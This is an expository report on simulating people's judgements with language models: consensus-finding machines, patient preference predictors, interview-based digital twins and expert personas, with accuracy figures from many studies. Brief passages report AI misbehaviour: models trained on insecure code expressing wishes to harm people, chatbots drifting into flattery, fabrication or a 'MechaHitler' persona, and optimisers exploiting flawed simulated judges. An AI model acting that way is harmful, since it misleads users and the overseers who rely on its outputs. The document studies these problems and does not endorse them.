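The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, predicts people's preferences as one step in a longer process, and those people then say whether they like the result. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five.

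Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) uses all the paragraphs to draft 16 statements that the group might endorse. A second model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, which the real people rank. They then criticise their favourite in writing, and the machine uses the criticisms to revise the statements for another vote.

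The second model is a simulated judge, since it reads 16 drafts so that five people don't have to. Its input is the question, one person's paragraph and one draft, and its output is a score r. Tessler and colleagues trained it on rankings by earlier participants, which they split into pairs of drafts. The model turns two scores into a probability:

P(the person prefers draft 1 to draft 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

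If draft 1 scores one point more than draft 2, the model assigns a 73% chance that the person prefers draft 1. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the choices people made.

The same model is used for every participant, and its only information about each one is the paragraph, which averaged 65 words, and later the criticism. The model can therefore be used for new people, but so little text is weak evidence of what a person thinks.

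An earlier version was trained on heavily filtered ratings. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had participants rate every statement twice, and discarded the ratings of about a third of them, who had contradicted themselves too often. They also left out any pair of statements that a person had rated within one point of each other on a seven-point scale. Both choices make sense for training, since a model can't learn anything from random answers, but they meant that the model learned only from consistent people with clear preferences. Feld's two-point preference for plan A is the sort of close call that they removed.

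The Habermas Machine combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. For every pair of drafts, it counts how many of the five people would prefer each one. A draft that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, the method compares chains of victories from one draft to another, rates each chain by its narrowest victory, and favours the draft with the stronger chains.

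A simulated vote can be more or less accurate than the individual predictions behind it, depending on how divided the group is. Suppose the model predicts each person's choice between two drafts correctly 75% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If all five people prefer draft X, the simulated vote picks X 90% of the time. If they prefer X by three to two, it picks X only 62% of the time. The method can therefore find popular statements without predicting any one person very accurately.

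In one experiment with 75 groups, real participants chose the machine's statement over a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were members of the groups, not professionals, and were promised a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. This comparison tests the drafting and the ranking together. Bakker and colleagues had earlier separated the two steps by running their system with and without the ranking. On questions that divided a group, the full system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% without the ranking. The predictor's top-ranked drafts were therefore more acceptable to real people, at least when it ranked only 16.

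Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some people's opinions out of the system's input. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less, on the seven-point scale, than the people whose opinions were used, although they rated the writing just as highly. This is evidence that the statements reflected particular people's views, but it doesn't isolate the predictor's contribution, because the drafting model didn't receive the missing opinions either.

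Rounds lasted about 15 minutes, and in 30% of them participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's. A prediction based on the opening paragraph can therefore be out of date within minutes. The written criticisms help with this. Groups preferred the revised statements to the original ones about two-thirds of the time, and in a separate experiment they preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that didn't.

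A later system, described in *Habermolt* (2026), relies more heavily on the simulated voters. Its AI representatives rank the statements and can add new ones if they judge that an important position is missing. The Schulze method again picks the winner, which is the statement most agreeable to the representatives. Finding out whether the people they represent would agree requires asking those people.

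Training may also matter less than it used to. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their small trained model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they prompted but did not train. In Fan and colleagues' more recent experiment with quantum researchers, Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well with a written profile as with the trained predictor.

### Predicting the people who disagree

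The Habermas Machine looks for statements that most people will accept, whereas Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) started from disagreement in *Jury Learning*. They used a data set of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier trained on such data gives one answer for everybody, usually the majority's.

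Their model combines the text of a comment with what it has learned about the individual rater and about groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. They tested it on 5,000 comments not used in training. The ordinary classifier's predictions of a person's rating were off by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version of the model given only the rater's groups and 0.61 for the full version. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from adding information about the individual, although most raters had labelled only about 20 comments each.

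This looks like much better grounding than Fan and colleagues achieved, since fitting their model to individual researchers hardly improved it, though some of the difference may reflect only how harsh each rater is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work on the same data in which adding or subtracting a fixed number for each person made predictions far more accurate. That adjustment helps predict a person's ratings but not which of two options they will choose. If Feld gives every plan five points less than her colleagues do, her preference between two plans stays the same.

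Group averages were easier to predict than individual ratings. For 550 groups of ten raters, the model's prediction of the group's average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries of 12, choosing how many seats went to people of each gender, race and political affiliation. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. A team simulating a panel of safety researchers would also have to choose whom to include, however accurate its individual predictors were.

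More recent work suggests that the people most worth modelling individually are also the hardest to model. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate individual evaluators of AI responses and found that those who diverged from the consensus were harder to predict, as were those who often gave neutral ratings. If Feld usually agreed with her colleagues, a model of the average researcher would be enough. A predictor built for her is worth having for the cases where she disagrees with them.

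Asking people to think before they state their preferences might help. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine participants each spent about 18 minutes in a structured dialogue with a system that turned their answers into a model of their preferences. They then judged 50 cases based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The personal models matched 65% of the judgements, against 53% for a simpler system. With nine people, the true advantage could be from 4 to 27 percentage points, but the approach gets closer to a considered verdict than quick ratings do.

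Accuracy of this kind may be the wrong thing to measure. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that a personal model's accuracy in ranking finished answers does not predict how well it works in deployment, where it often has to steer a language model's answer while that answer is being written.

### Patients who can no longer answer

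All these experiments could compare a prediction with the person's own answer. Doctors often have to guess what a patient wants without such an answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to continue.

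In many countries, relatives in such a case are supposed to use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. Researchers can test how well people do this by giving a healthy person hypothetical medical situations and asking a relative to guess that person's answers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases or more. Earp and colleagues describe relatives as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. The two descriptions are compatible if the review's average also includes easier cases.

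A husband who has lived with S for years has far more information about her than any predictor in this section had about its subjects, so an error rate of a third is sobering. But a program can sometimes match that rate with no information about the individual patient. If 70% of people would refuse a certain treatment, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 70% of the time. The original *patient preference predictor* refines this idea. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and using characteristics such as age, education and religion to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Earp and colleagues think such a predictor might well be more accurate than most relatives.

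Critics objected that a decision about S should depend on her own values, not on other women of her age. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model trained further on S's emails, social media posts, medical records and past treatment decisions. Ideally, S would also have answered questions about hypothetical illnesses while she was well, and developers could give those answers extra weight by repeating them more often during training. The model would predict which treatment S would want, how much say she would want her family to have, and how sure she would be.

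In 2024 the predictor was only a proposal. Its supporting evidence came from other tasks, such as predicting film ratings and imitating the writing of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Earp and colleagues said they knew of no work on medical preferences beyond their own informal experiments. Two years later, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proposal's originators answered their critics but still wrote about what the predictor would do "if realized". There is therefore no accuracy figure for the predictor to compare with the relatives' two-thirds.

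Another 2026 paper, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, gives its verdict on personalised predictors (P4s) in its title. Feld's case can illustrate this kind of dilemma. If she wrote a clear opinion of training against lie detectors, her colleagues can read it without a predictor. If she wrote nothing relevant, the predictor has to guess from her opinions on other subjects. Between these cases, a predictor could help by finding a pattern across thousands of emails that no colleague has time to read, though its mistakes would also be hardest to spot there.

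### When nobody can correct the model

A wrong prediction usually does little harm while the person can still respond to it. A participant in the Habermas Machine experiments who disliked the winning statement could vote against it and explain why, and the system used the explanation to write the next draft. S can't object to a prediction in this way. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have preferred. Her earlier answers to hypothetical questions are the best available check, but people don't always make the choices they said they would.

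Her record also stops growing, and some of it may already be out of date. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old material, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect their values. This works only for changes the person noticed and had time to report. For Feld, the problem would get worse every year as AI research continued. A predictor trained on her opinions from 2026 would eventually have to judge methods she had never heard of, and nobody could ask her whether they had changed her mind.

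Language models can write confidently about things they are guessing, which could hide all this. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to report its uncertainty so that families don't rely on it too much. Developers could check those reports while the person was still well. If Feld agreed with only 60% of the predictions that her model had called 90% certain, they would know to distrust its confidence later. But a informative test would take a lot of her time. With 50 test questions, a predictor that is right 75% of the time would quite often score as low as 69% or as high as 81% by luck, so the test could not reliably show that it was better than a relative who is right two-thirds of the time. Combining results from thousands of patients would show which is better on average, but that would be little guide to which is better for someone with unusual views.

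A predictor that is only slightly more accurate than relatives may be good enough in a hospital, because the doctors have to decide about S's feeding tube, and doing nothing is also a decision. Many patients might accept a machine's help. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. A company choosing between two research plans has more freedom. If its predictor of a dead or absent Feld gives an uncertain answer about plan B, the company can reject both plans or ask a living researcher.

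## Language-model twins built from interviews and surveys

Developers can build a digital twin of Nora Feld from almost anything she has told people about herself, whereas a trained predictor needs her past verdicts on similar questions, which may be few. The twin's language model already contains much general knowledge about people, so developers only have to add facts about Feld and prompt it to answer as she would.

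The simplest way to build a language-model twin of a person is to put their interview transcript or past survey answers in the prompt. The model stays the same, so it can simulate someone else when given a different transcript. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers so that its weights change.

### Two hours of conversation

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues made twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Each time the researchers asked a twin a question, they gave the model that person's whole transcript. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compares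 this to a good friend or a therapist guessing how someone would answer.

The participants and their twins then completed the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins' answers matched their participants' answers 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random choices.

The participants took the tests again two weeks later and repeated 81% of their survey answers. Park and colleagues used this to calculate *normalised accuracy*:

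normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats.

If Feld repeats 80% of the answers when asked again, and a twin matches 68% of them, the twin scores 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. The interview twins also averaged 0.85. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology averaged 0.71.

The twin in the example has a normalised accuracy of 0.85 but gets 32 answers in 100 wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that the score is not a rate of agreement. A score of 1 doesn't mean the copy is perfect either. In the earlier example with three possible answers, Feld would repeat her own answer only 38% of the time, while a program that always outputs "plan A" would match her 50% of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 1.32.

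The bottom of the scale is misleading too. In 2026 Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a slightly smaller set of questions. Always giving the most common answer to each question, using no information about the individual, matched people's answers 59.3% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The last column of the table therefore shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes.

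| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

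By this measure, the demographic twin is nearly useless, but the interview gives the model a lot of information about the individual. The fine-tuned model did best, but it was trained on participants' answers from the same study, and no such answers would exist for a research plan that no one has judged yet.

The interview is useful partly because it reveals some of the survey answers. The transcripts contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A conversation about Feld's childhood and politics would reveal much less about her opinion of lie detectors for language models. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict answers about exercise.

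### Almost as accurate without the person

Survey questions about familiar subjects are a fairly easy test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and privacy, and measured 164 outcomes. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and made the twins by giving those answers to GPT-4.1.

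They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's. If Feld answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. This measure is more forgiving than counting exact matches, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Gap closed between random and perfect | Correlation across people |
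|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |

In the third column, the figure for the full twins is (0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (1 − 0.629), or 32%. Twins with only demographic facts also close about 32% of the gap, and the tiny difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Even a model given no information about the person closes 28%. Reaching 100% is unrealistic because people are inconsistent, but the hundreds of extra answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

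They did more for the correlation, which Peng and colleagues calculated separately for each outcome. The correlation is high if people who give high answers have twins who also give high answers. It is a better test of individuality than accuracy is, because a model that gives everyone the same sensible answer can be quite accurate without distinguishing one person from another.

Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel over their lives. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both people, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. One of the studies had a similar result, with the correlation rising from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

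That outcome was exceptional. The average correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04). Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in 2024, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across different questions within each person. A model can score well on that measure just by predicting which opinions are popular.

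Correlation across people also has a weakness when the twin is meant to be a judge. As with the toxicity ratings, a twin can score well just by matching how harshly Feld marks, even if it can't predict which of two plans she prefers.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and found five:

1. Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the people's own.
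2. Stereotyping: the full twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographics alone.
3. Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. Ideological biases: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were also more favourable to technology, for example to hiring algorithms.
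5. Hyper-rationality: the twins tended to know facts their human counterparts did not, and made fewer of the usual errors of reasoning.

One exception to the last pattern was the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the classic one. Tests that use famous experiments may therefore measure a model's recall of psychology research rather than how well it imitates a person.

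A hyper-rational twin that knows more than Feld could avoid some of her errors, but comparing its answers with hers could not show whether a difference was an improvement or a copying error. The technological bias is more worrying, since Feld's job is to be sceptical about AI systems.

People also find it hard to guess where twins will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 respondents, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments. The effect on people fell within the 95% confidence interval of their predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins fell outside it in three.

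Five hundred answers about someone's personality and habits apparently contain limited information about how that person will respond to something new, so the language model was only part of the problem. For many of the outcomes, the researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 participants' answers to the question being predicted. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much, and the best twin of any kind reached a correlation of 0.232.

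The statistical model needed about 180 people's answers to a question to reach the same correlation as the twins, which needed none. This advantage would matter for a simulated judge, because nobody will have answered questions about a plan that an optimiser has just written.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a later study of the same group of people, describes a method meant to make the twins easier to check. It records which past answers affect a prediction, in what context and in which direction. With such a record, Feld could see whether her twin rejected plan B because of her views on training or because of her age. None of the rival methods that use a person's full answers performed detectably better.

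### Better results with richer data

In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues answered the criticism. They found the same problem in demographic twins, which agreed with a model given no information about the person 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with that model (64%).

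The team also measured eight kinds of distortion. Compared with demographic twins, the richer twins typically closed about half the gap to real people, but none of the distortions disappeared. In five psychology experiments, for example, demographic twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richer twins still exaggerated them by a factor of 4.9. An optimiser could exploit a judge that overreacts to changes in wording or circumstances.

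Hyper-rationality, which showed up in games where participants decided how much real money to share or risk, did not improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' guesses were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. So two hours of interview and a long survey revealed people's opinions but not how they would act when money was at stake. Feld's verdict on a dangerous system would also have consequences.

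Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and two others have stakes in this kind of business. They report that the study's design, data collection and first analyses came before the companies were founded, but the revisions came after.

A German study provides independent evidence that richer data helps. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made twins of 500 participants in the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. They gave three fairly small open models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, up to 766 of each person's answers and tested them on 183 others. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%. Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, which is three times the average in the funhouse-mirrors study.

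Qwen 3 scored 65–66% with no information about the person and 76.2% with all the available information. Going from basic demographics to the full set of answers raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the third of questions where the uninformed model did worst, and by 2.2 points on the third where it did best. The twins therefore captured some of the ways individuals differ from the typical German.

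With the full set of answers, all three models were also more accurate when they read the original questions and answers than when they read a written summary. One participant had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a question about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary reduced this to a statement that she doesn't get annoyed. A summary of Feld's opinions could similarly lose the difference between a mild doubt and a firm objection.

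However, about two-thirds of the test questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values and personality. The researchers had also split one pool of questions at random, so many test questions were closely related to questions whose answers the twins had been given. Someone's rent and household size, for example, are strong clues to other facts about their housing. Judging an unfamiliar research plan is more like the tasks in the new studies, where Peng and colleagues found much weaker results.

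### How a good average can hide the wrong person

Suppose Feld and a typical colleague would agree on 85 out of 100 plans. A twin that always gives the typical colleague's verdict is right 85% of the time, but wrong on all 15 plans where Feld's judgement differs. Another twin gets 75 of the 85 ordinary cases right and 8 of the 15 unusual ones. It scores slightly lower overall, at 83%, even though it is the only one that has learned anything about Feld.

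Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, a study of 125 Facebook users. They gave each user's posts to GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as that user. They then compared the models' trait scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the user's real scores.

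For openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average when it answered one question at a time. Drawing scores at random from the general population's distribution gave an error of 0.68, so GPT-4 seemed to have learned something from the posts. But Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts. The researchers then split the users by their real scores:

| Users' real openness | GPT-4's average error |
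|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

Most of these users were very open, with a median score of 4.25. GPT-4 did well on them, but on the least open quarter it did worse than random draws from the population.

More text did not reliably reduce the error. Even when told a user's real trait scores, most of the models could not produce matching answers for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 did best, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. These models are old or small, and the posts averaged fewer than 900 words per person, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with a long interview. Checking people with unusual scores separately is useful when testing any twin.

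He and colleagues applied a similar check to people who judge AI systems' answers, which is close to the job of a simulated judge. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with ties allowed. The twins were language models given up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements. In the best setup, the model was also given the annotator's spoken explanations and matched 58.1% of new harmlessness judgements, compared with 48.2% for the same model without any examples.

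The annotators disagreed with the majority on about a fifth of the comparisons. A model of the typical annotator gets all of these wrong by definition. Averaged over all the setups, the twins got 37% of them right for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three possible verdicts. Overall, the twins were no better than a program that always guesses each annotator's most frequent verdict. But the explanations helped more than anything else the researchers tried, so Feld's reasons for her past verdicts might improve a twin more than a longer list of verdicts would.

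### Finance chiefs and doctors

Individual differences matter more in professional judgement, because experts who know the same facts often disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a 2026 study of clinical decisions, tested models that had no particular expert to imitate. Physicians disagreed strongly about the same cases, with a median disagreement equivalent to a split of about 72% to 28%. But when the researchers put each case to a model ten times, 11 of the 12 models typically made the same choice every time. The models' answers were no more varied on cases that divided the physicians more. An uninstructed model is therefore more like one very consistent doctor than a sample of the profession, and there is no reason to expect its choices to match those of any particular real doctor.

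In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) ran the most extensive test with real professionals. They used a quarterly survey in which the finance chiefs of American companies rate their optimism about the economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 answers from 2002 to 2025, they told GPT-5.4 to act as the executive who gave it, on the date of the answer. The model received details of the company and any earlier ratings by the executive, and could search the web for information from before the survey. The individual ratings had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them.

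The twins predicted answers much better when they had an executive's earlier ratings. They explained 10% of the variation in answers for executives with no earlier ratings, 33% for those with one to three, and 49% for those with more than three. Company details and web search together explained only about 10%. Without earlier ratings, the twins also gave nearly identical answers in any given quarter, varying only about 25% as much as the real answers.

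A twin could get such results by repeating the executive's usual level of optimism. Graham and colleagues checked for this by looking only at how each executive departed from their own average, after removing changes that all executives shared that quarter. The twins still predicted some of these departures, but a ten-point rise in the twin's rating now went with a rise of 2.8 points in the executive's, compared with 5.7 points before these adjustments. The twins also did worse on a more specific question, the company's expected revenue growth, explaining only 7% of the variation.

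This is good evidence that a twin can learn something about a professional's judgement from a handful of past answers. The task is still much easier than Feld's, because the executives answered the same question every quarter and the test compared only the final numbers. Graham and colleagues do not claim that the model reasons as the executive does. Feld would have to read an unfamiliar plan, find its weak point and perhaps change her mind halfway through. None of these experiments tests whether a twin would match her reasoning over that many steps.

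*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, recommends testing a twin on new cases that the real person has decided from comparable information. It also suggests comparing the twin with an ordinary AI assistant that knows the person's preferences, to see whether the twin captures anything more.

Such a test would take Feld about 133 hours, since a hundred fresh pairs of plans would require 200 careful assessments at 40 minutes each. Measuring how often she agrees with herself would take another 133 hours.

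## Language models speaking as an expert or researcher

A digital twin needs a real person's answers, but a persona can be invented. In a few seconds, a user can write "You are an experienced AI safety researcher" above plans A and B. The model will then choose a plan and give the kind of reasons a safety researcher might give. No other simulated judge is as easy to create, but it is unclear whose judgement the model's choice reflects.

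### One model, many characters

Developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this requires modelling people. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, a model needs some idea of what he thinks and how he talks. To continue a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job, it has to keep track of what each of them knows.

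*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics and a character in its output to something that happens under those laws. The same model can therefore produce a careful researcher in one text and a careless one in another.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with a game of twenty questions. The model writes that it has thought of an object, then answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the player asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never chose one at the start. Likewise, a persona of Nora Feld might have no opinion of plan B until it writes one, and a second run might produce the opposite opinion.

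After the first stage, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", which turns it into a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Marks and colleagues argue that this second stage mostly refines one of the characters the model can already play. They call this view the *persona selection model* and credit janus, Shanahan and others with earlier versions of it.

Some of their evidence comes from side effects of training. Models that learn to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also start expressing a wish to harm people. On the persona account, someone who adds security holes to code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is just following instructions, and the side effect disappears. Developers who train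 a persona of Feld to be lenient about one kind of plan might therefore make her careless about other things too.

The account suggests that when somebody asks a finished assistant to be Feld, one character is playing another. The Assistant character might cause some of the distortions in digital twins, such as their extra knowledge and liking for technology.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model could be an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, much like Wyeth's alien actress. At the other, it could be a neutral simulation engine, with only the characters having goals. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* adds that longer and more intensive second-stage training might make models less like characters, and that the amount of such training rose substantially in 2025. So the account may describe older models better than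 newer ones.

### Staying in character

A simulated judge is not much use if its personality changes while it works. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". Subtler changes include starting to flatter users or make up facts. The researchers found patterns of activity inside a model that control traits like these, so operators might be able to monitor them while a simulated judge works.

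Long conversations also weaken a persona. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that chatbots drifted significantly from their opening instructions within eight rounds, partly because they attended less to those instructions as the conversation grew. The models tested were much weaker than today's.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured how far a model's internal activity drifted from its usual Assistant character. Models drifted little in coding conversations and more when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Judging research plans seems more like coding, but a plan about whether language models lie could easily lead a model to reflect on itself.

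Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by keeping the activity within its normal range. But this holds the model to the Assistant's character, which a persona of Feld is supposed to depart from. A simpler precaution is to start a new conversation for every verdict, with the description of Feld at the top. The persona would then forget its earlier work, as a frozen emulation would.

### An expert who is nobody in particular

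Copying error has no meaning for an invented researcher, because there is no original. Operators can still ask real researchers whether they agree with the persona. If the researchers disagree, nobody can say whether the persona is wrong or just has different opinions, as another researcher might.

The persona's opinions presumably come from all the text by and about safety researchers in the model's training data, but a blend of many people's opinions can include a position that most of them reject. For example, three researchers might approve of plan B only if they believe both that the lie detector works now and that it will keep working after the model is trained against it.

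| | Works now | Will keep working | Approves of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Researcher 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most common answer on each belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A persona that adopts the most common belief on each point would approve of plan B, although two of the three researchers reject it. A language model doesn't count votes, but its training doesn't guarantee that a blended expert's beliefs fit together as one person's do.

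Baig and colleagues recorded safety researchers discussing proposals they had scored differently. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. An invented expert has to take a side on all of these questions, and its operators usually won't know which side it took or why.

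If the persona is a real, named person, the operators can ask that person about the model's answers. But if the model was trained on only a little of that person's writing, it will probably fill the gaps with the views of similar people.

### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to make it sound like him. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

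Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the language model's answers 51% of the time. The researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

This is impressive for such an old model, and today's models would probably fool more experts. But the experiment tested whether readers could recognise Dennett's answers, not whether the machine's answers matched his views. Experts could mistake an answer for Dennett's even if it defended a view he rejected, or spot a clumsy answer that stated his view correctly. Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were pretty good and would have endorsed a few of the best, but he thought some were nonsense or got his views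 wrong. His opinion of the content is better evidence about a simulated judge than the experts' guesses are. He died in 2024, so he can't assess the model's answers to new questions.

The difference between style and judgement matters even more when a model gives a verdict. Two paragraphs in Feld's style could be identical except that one recommends plan A and the other plan B. A reader could find both convincing without learning which plan she would choose.

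Training on text also puts little weight on which verdict the writer reaches. Suppose Feld's written verdict is 300 words long and a model's penalty averages 2 per word by the −ln q measure used for imitation learning, for a total of 600. Raising the probability the model gives her actual choice from 50% to 90% lowers that total by only about 0.6, or 0.1%. Almost all the other possible improvement comes from matching her vocabulary, grammar and habits of argument.

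*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared language models with whole research communities. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what scientists published in 2026. The models could cover a community's topics and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches it went on to pursue. In blind ratings by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Judging proposals is a different task from writing them, but a persona that writes convincing proposals may still judge them badly.

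### Predicting which proposal a safety researcher prefers

The TASTE benchmark, by Baig and colleagues, tests judgement directly, on material close to Feld's own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussions in pairs.

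The team then built pairs of proposals in which one researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. They kept a pair only if that researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs.

These filters removed close calls like Feld's choice between plans A and B. Even on the clear preferences that remained, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did much worse than the researchers.

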